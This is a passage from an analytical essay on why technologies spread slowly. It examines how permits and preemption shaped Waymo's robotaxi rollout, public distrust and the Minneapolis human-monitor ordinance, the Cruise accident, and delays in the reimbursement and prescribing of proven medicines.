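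Even if Congress had passed the highway bill, driverless trucks would have gained little at first. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* points out that the bill gives the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard and changes nothing on the road until then.

### California's two agencies

In California, a robotaxi company needs permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars can use public roads, first with a safety driver, then without one, and finally as part of a service. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company can carry passengers and charge them. After Zoox won its federal exemption, it planned to start charging for rides in Las Vegas the following month, but it still needed both agencies' permission to charge in San Francisco.

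Waymo began driving its employees around San Francisco without a safety driver in March 2022. The California Public Utilities Commission let it charge the public for rides throughout the city in August 2023, 17 months later. But Waymo would probably have spent some of that time testing anyway. In Arizona, where it needed no comparable permits, it first drove on public roads with nobody at the wheel in November 2017 and didn't open the service to the public until October 2020. Waymo had more to learn the first time, but the permits probably delayed the San Francisco service by much less than 17 months.

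In mid-August 2026, the CPUC approved a much larger service area for Waymo, covering 18 counties (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo opened in San Diego, one of the new counties, in September. It could hardly have prepared a whole city in a few weeks, so the permit was probably the last thing it was waiting for.

The agencies can also withdraw permission. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025 and stopped them voluntarily in May 2026 because its cars had trouble with construction zones (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). It resumed them at the end of July. In early November, three of its cars entered a closed section of freeway, and a day later another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The DMV added a freeway ban to Waymo's permit on November 11 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo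 Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, although the ban applied only in California (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). This delay is mostly technical rather than regulatory, since Waymo had stopped for the same fault in May without being ordered to. But the DMV now decides when it can resume in California.

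Waymo seems to lose about a tenth of its rides when it doesn't offer freeway trips. Its California service averaged about 288,000 rides a week in July and August, down from a peak of 330,400 in April, and rose to 357,000 in September after freeway trips returned. Lower summer demand may explain part of the dip.

### What cities can do

San Diego's city council had no vote on whether Waymo could operate there. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved the service over a formal protest by the local transit agency, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*. In September the council unanimously passed a resolution asking the state to let cities decide (Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026)). It also asked the regional airport authority to ban driverless cars from the airport. Neither request is binding,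 though airport access can matter a lot to a taxi company.

Philadelphia has even less power. Pennsylvania law makes the state's transport department the only regulator of driverless vehicles. This is an example of preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from regulating something. Once the state certifies a company for driverless operation, the company only has to give the city 10 days' notice, as PhillyVoice (2026) reports. When the city council held a hearing in May 2026, Waymo sent written testimony but no representative.

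State preemption prevents individual cities from blocking driverless cars, so it should speed up adoption. Ohio's legislature is considering a bill with the same aim, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations*. But preemption also allows a single decision to block driverless cars across the whole state.

### Places where the law still requires a driver

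Waymo has tested its cars in Washington, D.C., for two years and driven more than 300,000 miles there, but the law requires a person behind the wheel. A bill before the city's council would allow driverless taxis by 2028 and cap them at 800 across all companies (FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*). Waymo had planned to open in Washington in 2026, so the law may delay the service by about two years. Nobody can be certain the service would have been ready in 2026, because the company hasn't been able to test there without a driver.

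New York is a weaker example of a service that lacks only permission. PhillyVoice reports that Waymo's testing permits in New York City expired in April 2026 and that officials had not renewed them. Waymo has had less chance to prepare there, so it would still have technical work to do if the state legalised robotaxis tomorrow. The law would have caused some of that delay too.

### Britain and China

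Britain's Parliament passed a national law on driverless vehicles in 2024. The government expected it to take full effect in the second half of 2027, but planned to let companies run small pilot services from spring 2026. Waymo, which wants to open in London, will have to wait for detailed rules but won't need separate permission under a different law in each part of the country.

In China, city governments license robotaxis district by district. The technology company Baidu began charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, a year before Waymo could do so throughout San Francisco. Baidu reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, about six months after Waymo did. Early permission did not give Baidu a lasting lead in rides, though wages, fares and traffic differ too much between the two countries for a precise comparison.

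### From a research project to half a million rides a week

| Date | Stage |
| --- | --- |
| 2009 | Google starts its self-driving car project |
| November 2017 | Waymo tests cars on public roads near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens its driverless service near Phoenix to the public |
| May 2024 | 50,000 paid rides a week |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |

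The ride figures come from Oh, in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, and from Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. Paid rides grew tenfold in the 22 months to March 2026, which gives:

doubling time = 22 × ln(2) / ln(10) ≈ 6.6 months

At that pace, Waymo would have reached a million rides a week in October 2026. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in February that she expected this by the end of the year. But in early December the latest company figure was still "more than 500,000", according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

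California's official data also suggest that Waymo will miss the target of a million rides a week. About two thirds of the company's rides in the spring were in California. Rides there reached a record 357,000 a week in September, but that was only 8% above April's peak. If California stayed at its September level, Waymo would need about 643,000 rides a week in its other cities to reach a million, almost four times as many as in the spring. California's rides grew by 50% in the year to September, and at that rate they double about every 20 months.

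Waymo's fleet is still tiny. The June recall covered nearly 3,900 cars, probably almost the whole fleet, which is one for every 73,000 of the roughly 285 million vehicles registered in America. Judging by the two recalls, the fleet grew by about 30% in six months, a rate that would double it roughly every 16 months. If that rate continued, the fleet would reach 1% of American vehicles in about 2039.

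A robotaxi drives far more than a private car, so robotaxis' share of vehicles understates their share of driving. Waymo's 50 million miles a quarter are about one in every 16,000 miles Americans drive. Oh cites a JPMorgan forecast that Waymo will have 7% of the American ride-hailing market by 2030. Waymo could reach that share and still replace very few private cars.

### Why early forecasts were wrong

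In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. They were first able to do so after eight years, and only in part of the Phoenix area. In 2018, Waymo announced plans to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day. Eight years later, it provided about 71,000 trips a day. In 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in 2025, on a small scale and with an employee in each car.

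These forecasters underestimated how long it would take to turn an invention into a product. Google's test cars had driven 140,000 miles by October 2010, but with a person ready to take over. If a car mishandles a situation once every thousand miles, a test driver can step in. At that rate, a driverless taxi covering 200 miles a day would make a mistake every five days, and a fleet of 3,000 would make 600 a day.

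Most of these forecasts came from people whose companies needed investors and favourable laws, so they weren't neutral. But Waymo's slow progress in the most permissive states is good evidence that regulation wasn't the main reason the forecasts failed.

### What held robotaxis back where the law allowed them

Texas and Georgia legalised cars with no driver in 2017, and Florida did so in 2019. Waymo opened its service to the public in Austin and Atlanta only in 2025, and in Miami in 2026. State permission can explain very little of these gaps of six to eight years. The gaps don't measure any other single obstacle either, because a small company can't enter every city at once.

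The driving system was the biggest obstacle at first, and its faults still interrupt service. In May 2026, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News. A car that injures people much less often than human drivers do can still have a fault that makes the company stop using it in some conditions.

Each new city also takes preparation. Waymo's staff have driven its cars around Philadelphia to map the streets since July 2025, and the company was still using human drivers there the following May. Waymo needs depots, chargers, cleaners and technicians in each city too. But preparation seems to be getting much faster. The company expanded from six metropolitan areas in February 2026 to 15 by October, though it had hoped to add more than 20 cities during the year.

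The need for remote staff is probably a minor constraint. A car that is unsure what to do can stop and ask a person for help. Hubbard counts 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about one every 200 miles, or 73 an hour. If each took five minutes, an average of about six people would be helping cars at any one time, although Waymo would need more staff for busy hours and emergencies.

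Money is a more serious constraint. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Waymo's loss isn't public because the division includes other businesses. If Waymo accounted for half the loss and gave 500,000 rides a week, it lost nearly $160 per ride. Much of that money probably went to research and expansion rather than to the rides.

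Waymo can afford these losses for now because it raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. A company without such backing would have to grow more slowly or stop. Hyundai might supply Waymo with 50,000 cars, according to reports that Oh mentions. At an assumed $100,000 each, including sensors, those cars would cost $5 billion. Even with full permission, Waymo would need a lot more money to serve most of the country.

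It would also need passengers. Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and they drove 47.9% of the distance without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been preparing cars for new areas, or that the freeway pause left cars in the wrong places. A shortage of cars does not seem to have limited rides in California that summer.

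### How much of the delay permission explains

We can divide the delay only roughly, because several obstacles overlapped:

| Period and place | Main obstacles | What permission explains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009–2020, everywhere | A driving system that still needed a person | Almost nothing |
| 2020–2023, San Francisco | Adapting the system to a harder city, and permits | At most 17 months |
| 2024–2026, cities that allow robotaxis | Software faults, preparation, money and demand | Probably weeks or months in places such as San Diego |
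| 2024–2028, Washington | A law that requires a driver | About two years, if Waymo would have been ready in 2026 |

In San Francisco, permits account for at most about a tenth of the 14 years between the start of Google's project and the full paid service. But for most of that time, people there had no usable product. If we count only from 2020, when the service opened in Phoenix, permits account for up to half of the wait.

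The evidence is strongest for the years before 2020, because Waymo had permission in Arizona and still couldn't offer the service. It is weaker for the years since, when the lack of a national law may have discouraged companies from building cheaper vehicles without manual controls, or kept investors away. Nobody can count the robotaxis that companies never built, so these figures probably understate the effect of regulation.

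It is also unclear how much city bans on driverless cars have reduced the national number of rides. If Waymo is short of cars, opening New York would mostly move rides there from other cities. If it has spare cars, as it seemed to in California in the summer of 2026, opening a large new market could add many rides quickly.

Waiting for legal permission will probably account for more of the delay from now on, because Waymo is getting faster at preparing new cities. Where it was allowed to operate, Waymo added nine metropolitan areas in eight months, while Washington's bill would not bring robotaxis there until 2028.

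## Public distrust and organised opposition

People who distrust a technology may refuse to use it, which lowers demand. Those who expect to lose from it may organise and persuade a government to restrict it, which can stop supply even where many others want to buy. For example, voters and interest groups put pressure on the state and federal officials who decide where robotaxis can operate.

### Why people fear driverless cars

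The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first. Experts put it twentieth and motor vehicles first, because they judged risk mostly by annual deaths. The other groups also considered how much they dreaded a risk and whether it was new and hard to understand. Dread is strongest when people feel they have no control and can imagine a catastrophe.

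Driverless cars do badly on both counts. A passenger can't take the wheel, and few people understand how the software makes decisions. Pedestrians have even less control, since they never chose to take part.

But a passenger in an ordinary taxi has no control over the driving either, so lack of control can't fully explain why people fear robotaxis more. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested another explanation, that people forgive human mistakes more readily than a machine's. In five studies, participants saw an algorithm make forecasts, a person make forecasts, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who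 made the same mistake.

If passengers react the same way, a robotaxi company could lose their trust over mistakes that human drivers make more often. But the experiments involved forecasts and small sums of money, so they don't show how strong the effect is when people fear for their safety.

The aversion also seems to weaken when people have some influence over the result. In three later studies, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let participants choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A robotaxi company might get a similar benefit by letting passengers choose the route or ask the car to pull over.

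### How much safer the cars have to be

Peng Liu and colleagues asked people in China whether they would accept self-driving or human-driven cars at different levels of risk. Respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75 to 80% less risk. Waymo reports that its cars have about that advantage in injury crashes, with 82% fewer than human drivers. But Liu's question was about deaths, and nobody has enough data yet to make that comparison.

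People may also compare the car with themselves instead of with the average driver. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) connects extreme safety demands with algorithm aversion and with illusory superiority, the tendency of most people to think they are better than average. If a driver believes he crashes half as often as the average person, he would expect a driverless car that is 10% safer than average to crash 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as often as he does. A car that was 50% safer than average would seem only as safe as his own driving.

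This is a problem for the proposal by Kalra and Groves to allow driverless cars as soon as they are 10% safer. In their model, the cars save lives only if people use them, and many drivers would think they were giving up safety by switching. The objection is weaker for taxis, because a passenger who would otherwise call an Uber has no reason to compare the robotaxi with his own driving.

### Surveys and actual rides

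A 2017 survey by the American Automobile Association (AAA) found that 78% of Americans were afraid to ride in a self-driving car and 19% trusted the technology (Dizikes, 2017, *3 Questions*). In AAA's early 2025 survey, 61% of drivers were afraid and 13% trusted it. Fear and trust both fell because about a quarter of drivers in 2025 said they were unsure, whereas the two groups included nearly everyone in 2017. The surveys therefore don't clearly show how much opinion improved.

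People who have ridden in a robotaxi tend to trust driverless cars more than people who haven't, but this doesn't prove that the ride changed their minds. Suppose 20% of people already trust driverless cars, and all of them take rides while no one else does. A survey would then find that every rider trusts the cars and no one else does, even if riding changed no one's mind. To measure the effect of riding, researchers would have to give free rides to people chosen at random and compare their views with those of people who didn't get one.

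People's behaviour is better evidence of demand than their answers to pollsters. Waymo's paid rides grew tenfold in the two years to March 2026, while most Americans were still afraid of the cars. The United States has about 240 million licensed drivers, so the 13% who trust driverless cars number about 31 million. If each took one robotaxi ride a year, that would be about 600,000 rides a week, more than Waymo provided in March. Many of them live in places without robotaxis, but a small service doesn't need most people to trust it.

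Reluctance matters more later in adoption. A company with 3,900 driverless cars can ignore people who are afraid of them, but a company that wants to replace most private cars can't. On the S-curve, reluctance mainly lowers the ceiling, K, and slows adoption among the last groups of customers.

### Vaccine refusal

When a product works well only if nearly everyone uses it, even a small minority of refusers can do a lot of damage. Measles spreads so easily that about 95% of people have to be immune to prevent outbreaks. In 1998, the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a study of only 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Larger studies found no link, and the journal that published his paper later retracted it.

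In England, the share of children who had received the MMR vaccine by their second birthday fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Uptake was already falling slightly when Wakefield's paper came out. But uptake of the other vaccines for young children stayed high, so worry about MMR probably caused most of the fall.

The drop of 12 percentage points in uptake more than doubled the share of unvaccinated children, from 8% to 20%. Uptake took about nine years to recover from its low point. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to more than 1,300 in 2008.

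In this case distrust reversed the spread of a medicine that doctors had used for years, even though there was no shortage, ban or new evidence of harm. Most parents still had their children vaccinated, but those who did not reduced the benefit to others. If a fifth of commuters refused to use robotaxis, they would barely reduce the benefit to the rest.

### Why a few losers can defeat many winners

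Political opposition can also block a product that would benefit most people. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

A hypothetical city has 10,000 rideshare drivers and 400,000 residents who sometimes ride with them. Robotaxis would cost each driver $10,000 a year in income, after allowing for other work they could find, and save each rider $300 a year. Attending a council hearing would take an evening, which each person values at $40, and one more speaker would raise their side's chance of winning by one percentage point.

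| | Drivers | Residents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 10,000 | 400,000 |
| Effect on each person | −$10,000 a year | +$300 a year |
| Total effect | −$100 million a year | +$120 million a year |
| Expected benefit of attending | $100 | $3 |
| Cost of attending | $40 | $40 |

The residents would gain $20 million a year more than the drivers would lose, but only the drivers have a good reason to attend the council's hearing. A council that judged public opinion by the hearing would think nearly everyone opposed the cars. The drivers' votes may also count for more, because a driver may choose a candidate on this issue alone, while few residents would do so over $300.

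The example leaves out companies such as Waymo, which has far more to gain in a city than any one driver has to lose and pays staff to argue its case. People who find it hard to get a ride, such as some disabled residents, also have a strong reason to turn up. Opponents who each stand to lose a lot are therefore most likely to win where nobody on the other side stands to gain a lot.

### Minneapolis, autumn 2026

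Minneapolis had organised groups both for and against driverless cars. Waymo had been testing there since November 2025, with people behind the wheel and no paying passengers. Minnesota's legislature tried to write statewide rules in spring 2026, but its members couldn't agree on the cars' safety or economic effects. Several city council members then proposed a city ordinance called Workers Drive Minneapolis.

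The proposed rule would have required every robotaxi to carry a "human monitor" from October 2027. The monitor would have been a licensed driver, sitting in the driver's seat and paid at least the minimum wage. Robin Wonsley, who helped write the rule, argued that it would give the city time to study the cars and protect nearly 10,000 rideshare drivers, according to Mass Transit's *There's one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors*.

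The drivers' main argument was about income. Abdurshad Mohammed, who drives for Uber and Lyft, told the council that he spends his earnings on his family's needs and at local businesses. Justin Salisbury, a blind resident, replied that drivers sometimes cancel his rides suddenly and that disabled people miss out on jobs because they can't get transport (MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026)).

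Waymo called the ordinance a de facto ban, and a rough calculation supports this. In spring 2026, each of its cars gave roughly 18 paid rides a day. If a car operated for 16 hours a day and its monitor earned $16 an hour, the monitor would cost Waymo $256 a day, or about $14 a ride, on top of the cost of the technology meant to replace a driver.

The council passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 6 on October 1. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it the next day. In his letter to the council, he argued that a monitor would cancel out the benefits for riders who prefer a car without a driver, including people who fear being assaulted by a driver (CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*). He also objected that the ordinance didn't deal with emergency response, privacy or insurance. The council needed nine votes to override the veto and got seven on October 15, with five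 against.

The campaign has not yet caused any measurable delay. Waymo had not announced a launch date, and the monitor rule wouldn't have applied for another year. It is also unclear whether Minneapolis has the legal power to impose such a rule. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) reports that Frey's office thought the ordinance would invite the state to preempt the city.

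But the vote was too close for a company planning to expand to ignore. One more opponent on the council would have stopped the ordinance, and two more supporters would have overridden the veto. Wonsley plans to try again with other rules (FOX 9's *Minneapolis City Council votes on MPD overtime, driverless cars, mayor subpoena power*). In neighbouring St. Paul, the council voted 7–0 for a study of robotaxis so that it can write rules before the cars arrive (Mass Transit's *St. Paul seeks study of autonomous vehicles like Waymo*).

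### How long resistance can last

Frey compared rideshare drivers to elevator operators, whose jobs disappeared when elevators became automatic (FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026)). Railway firemen are a closer comparison, because their union won a rule that kept a person on board. Their main job was to tend the fire and boiler of a steam locomotive. Diesel locomotives have neither, but in 1937 American railways agreed to keep a fireman on most of them.

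The union argued that a second person in the cab made trains safer. The railways saw the job as a waste of money, and in 1959 they began campaigning to end it. Congress sent the dispute to arbitration in 1963, and the arbitrators let the railways cut most firemen's jobs on freight trains and in yards. The union resumed the dispute when that ruling expired, and the two sides settled only in 1972. The railways could then phase out the job as firemen retired or moved to other work.

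The resistance lasted 35 years, but it didn't stop the diesel locomotive, which had replaced nearly all steam engines by about 1960. Diesels saved so much on fuel and repairs that they were worth buying even with an unnecessary fireman on board. A robotaxi's main economic advantage is that it has no driver, so a similar rule requiring a person on board could stop the technology.

The settlement also suggests how to end such a fight. The railways got most of the savings, and the remaining firemen could keep their jobs. In the imaginary city, residents could compensate the drivers in full and still be $20 million a year better off. A small fee on robotaxi rides could pay for part of the compensation, but drivers would have to trust the city to keep paying them after they had lost their bargaining power.

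### The Cruise accident

An accident can turn general distrust into government action within weeks. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then began pulling over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour.

According to Cruise, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it pulled the car over instead of keeping it still. It also failed to detect that the car was already in the outermost lane. Most human drivers who had just hit someone would get out and look before moving the car.

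Cruise made things worse when it met officials the next day. The California DMV (2023) said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and got the full video ten days after the meeting. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the cars might respond dangerously to other accidents and because Cruise had withheld information it needed to judge their safety.

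Lawyers hired by Cruise interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. They concluded that the company had tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted it in three meetings, and that staff had wrongly relied on the video instead of explaining what it showed. They found no proof of intent to deceive, but called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". Their conclusion about intent deserves some caution because Cruise paid for the investigation.

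Cruise stopped driving nationwide, and its chief executive left. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, ended funding for the robotaxis. GM (2024) attributed the decision to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition, and didn't mention the accident. Money was a serious problem. General Motors had lost $1.9 billion on Cruise in the first nine months of 2023, and Ford had shut down its own robotaxi company, Argo, in 2022 without a similar scandal (Los Angeles Times (2023)).

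The accident and Cruise's handling of it clearly caused the suspension. They probably also contributed to GM's withdrawal, since Cruise lost time and staff while Waymo kept growing. But a company with the same financial losses might have withdrawn even without the accident.

The damage to the rest of the industry was limited. San Francisco's city attorney used Cruise's suspension to ask the state again to reverse the expansion of robotaxis (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023), but Waymo kept its permits. Regulators could treat the accident as one company's failure because a competitor with a better record was driving on the same streets.

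### Harms that crash rates miss

Opponents of robotaxis often have better reasons than the psychology of risk suggests. On July 8, 2026, the head of NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews (NHTSA 2026). The letter described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the excuse that these were rare cases, called developers to meetings by the end of the month and threatened enforcement against those that didn't fix serious problems.

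The letter matters more because the agency wants the industry to succeed. At the same time, the agency was loosening vehicle standards and speeding up exemptions (NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*). It didn't ban anything in the letter, but it warned developers that its support depends on how their cars behave around emergency crews.

Crash statistics don't include the harm done when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, even if the patient dies because of the delay. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. To cancel that benefit, delays to emergency vehicles would have to cause about as many deaths or serious injuries over the same distance. That seems unlikely, but NHTSA didn't say how many of these incidents there were, so it's hard to be sure.

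California's freeway ban in November 2026 is another example. According to Waymo, the incidents behind it involved no collisions, so they did not raise the company's crash rate. But a car that drives into a closed lane where people are working is dangerous even if it has not yet hit anyone.

Driverless cars can also fail together in a way that tired drivers don't, because a software fault can affect a whole fleet on the same day. CBS News reports that Waymo's cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco and disrupted traffic during the city's Fourth of July fireworks. If a thousand cars stop at once, they can block streets that fire engines need, even if stopping was the cautious response for each car on its own.

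Driverless cars can have more crashes in total even as their crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times found that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because the company put more of them on the road, although its crash rate per million miles was falling. For example, if a fleet drives four times as far and its crash rate falls by a quarter, it has three times as many crashes. Residents see those crashes but not the ones that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

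Other objections have little to do with safety. Critics worry about who can see the recordings from the cars' cameras. Senator Ed Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the people who guide cars remotely, after finding that companies' standards for these workers vary widely (Markey (2026)). The drivers in Minneapolis could be right that they will lose their incomes even if every safety claim about Waymo is true. More crash data wouldn't resolve their objection, because it is about who should bear the losses from the change.

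## Why proven medicines reach patients slowly

Beta-blockers, the heart drugs that the FDA was late to approve, spread slowly even though nobody campaigned against them. In the mid-1990s, more than a decade after a trial showed that they prevent deaths after a heart attack, only about half of suitable older patients in America left hospital with a prescription for one. Approval only allows a company to sell a medicine. Someone then has to agree to pay for it, experts have to recommend it, a doctor has to prescribe it and the patient has to take it.

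The losses at these steps compound. If insurers cover a medicine for 80% of the people who could benefit from it, doctors prescribe it to 80% of those people, and 80% of those patients take it properly, only 51% of the people who could benefit will do so.

### Waiting for someone to pay

The European Union approves most new medicines for all its members at once, but each country decides separately whether its public health system will pay. Newton, Stoddart and colleagues (2026), in *EFPIA Patients W.A.I.T. Indicator 2025 Survey*, measured the wait between these two decisions for 168 medicines that won approval from 2021 to 2024. The median across the EU was 532 days, or about a year and a half. The survey also covers some countries outside the EU:

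| Country | Median wait | Share of the 168 medicines available by January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 56 days | 93% |
| Austria | 259 days | 85% |
| England | 282 days | 61% |
| Italy | 393 days | 79% |
| Spain | 479 days | 69% |
| France | 520 days | 60% |
| Poland | 655 days | 46% |
| Romania | 1,201 days | 17% |

Patients in Germany get new medicines quickly mainly because the country pays for a medicine from the day it goes on sale and negotiates the price afterwards. Most other countries negotiate first. In England, even after the national assessment body recommends a medicine, local health services usually have up to 90 days to fund it, according to OHE's *How long are patients WAITing for new treatments?* (2026).

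The gap between countries is probably wider than the table suggests, because the waits include only medicines that had become available by January 2026. A medicine approved at the end of 2024 could add a wait of at most about a year. If a country takes three years to cover it, the figures leave out that wait. They also leave out medicines that never reach the European regulator. *Where do Europeans wait longest for new medicines?* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) reports that 193 of the 526 medicines the FDA approved from 2016 to 2025 had no EU approval.

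The survey comes from the drug industry's European federation, EFPIA, which would like governments to pay sooner. Belgium's public health insurer, NIHDI (2026), has the opposite interest, and its own records show that companies cause part of the delay. The average wait in Belgium was 573 days:

- 196 days before the company first asked for reimbursement
- 299 days for the application that succeeded, including 145 days when the process was on hold, for example while the two sides negotiated a contract
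- the other 78 days mostly between a failed application and a new one

For 36 of the 168 medicines, companies had not applied in Belgium. About a third of those 36 had no alternative that the insurer covers. A company may have good commercial reasons not to apply. Many governments look at prices abroad when they set their own, so a low price in a small country can reduce what the company earns in a large one. EFPIA's *The root causes of unavailability of innovative medicines and delay in access* (2026) describes an industry commitment to apply in every EU country within two years of approval, where local systems permit it. Patients could still wait a long time even if companies keep this commitment.

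Some of this delay is reasonable, because it is sensible for an insurer to refuse to pay more than a medicine is worth, and bargaining takes time. But no one is bargaining during the 196 days before a company applies. Payers can also start covering a medicine before every doubt is settled. Of the 87 medicines that Belgium now covers, 51 are on temporary contracts because their benefits or costs are still uncertain.

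### Guidelines and the 17-year figure

Few doctors have time to read every trial, so they rely on guidelines, reviews and textbooks, which can lag far behind the evidence. In 1992 the cardiologist Elliott Antman and colleagues compared experts' published advice on treating heart attacks with the trial results available when the advice was published. By 1973, the combined trials showed that clot-dissolving drugs saved lives, but most experts didn't recommend them for routine use until about 13 years later.

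People often say that research takes 17 years to reach practice. The figure goes back to a paper that Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren published in 2000. They took nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and beta-blockers after a heart attack, and compared how many eligible patients received each one with the number of years since its landmark trial. Use had risen by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, which gives:

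years until half of patients receive it = 50 / 3.2 ≈ 15.6

Balas and Boren added about a year for a journal to accept and publish the trial, which brings the total to nearly 17 years. That is the time from a finished study to use in half of eligible patients. It doesn't include the years of laboratory work and testing before the study, and the first patients benefit much sooner.

The calculation assumes that use rises in a straight line, although adoption usually follows an S-curve. Several of the nine procedures are screening tests rather than medicines, and health officials were tracking them partly because doctors used them too little. The average is therefore probably too long for a typical new drug. Two other estimates came to 17 years, but they measured different parts of the process, so they don't confirm this one. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and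 Grant) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few were comparable.

### How doctors learn about a drug

In the 1950s, the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities began prescribing tetracycline, a new antibiotic. They asked the doctors which colleagues they turned to for advice and discussion, then used prescription records to find when each first prescribed the drug. Doctors with more ties to colleagues tended to start earlier. The study became a classic example of a technology spreading from person to person, as in the epidemic models of adoption.

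*Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) offered a simpler explanation, which was the drug company's marketing. Lederle, which launched tetracycline in November 1953, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in America in the first year, about two a week. When Coleman's team asked doctors what had first influenced them, 57% named a salesman and only 7% a colleague. But 28% named a colleague as their last source of information before they adopted the drug, compared with 5% who named a salesman.

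Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalysed 121 of the doctors over 17 months. They estimated each doctor's chance of starting in a given month from his own characteristics, how many of his contacts had already started and how much the companies had advertised. To measure advertising, they counted pages in three medical magazines and let a quarter of the effect fade each month:

advertising effect this month = new advertising + 0.75 × last month's effect

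When the model left out advertising, doctors with the most exposure to colleagues who already prescribed the drug had two to three times the odds of starting to prescribe it in a given month as doctors with no such exposure. Once the model included advertising, the effect of colleagues was no longer statistically significant.

This makes the original evidence for contagion weak, but it doesn't prove that colleagues had no influence. The advertising measure is the same for every doctor in a given month, so its estimated effect could include the effect of anything else that was rising at the time, such as the number of colleagues who already used the drug. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a later study of doctors in Manhattan, found that both marketing and contagion mattered, with contagion adding about 11% to the effect of marketing.

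Tetracycline was also an easy drug to adopt. It resembled antibiotics doctors already knew, cost the same and had fewer side effects. Doctors could also see within days whether it worked. They may need more reassurance from colleagues before prescribing a toxic cancer drug.

*The Local Influence of Principal Investigators on Technology Adoption* (Agha and Molitor, 2014) matched the authors and sites of trials for 21 new cancer drugs with claims from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. Because different drugs had lead investigators in different regions, Agha and Molitor could separate a local investigator's influence from a region's general enthusiasm for new drugs. Patients in the lead investigator's region were at first 36% more likely to receive the drug, but the gap disappeared within four years.

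Doctors everywhere could read the same published results, so much of the early gap probably reflects differences in knowledge or confidence. Lead investigators may be too enthusiastic about drugs they helped to test, so the other regions weren't necessarily too slow.

### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Beta-blockers were cheap, and doctors had long prescribed them for other conditions. *Technology Adoption From Hybrid Corn to Beta Blockers* (Skinner and Staiger, 2005) found that the American states that were slow to use them after heart attacks had often been slow to adopt hybrid corn and tractors too. Use of the drugs was closely related to a state's high school graduation rate in 1928 and to its social capital, roughly how much people trust each other and take part in community life. Use wasn't related to income, population density or spending on heart attack patients.

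These results are evidence against Griliches's view that differences in education between areas were too small to matter, though there are only 50 states to compare. Graduation rates from 1928 can't have directly affected what a doctor prescribed in the 1990s, so they probably reflect some lasting difference between states that is hard to measure.

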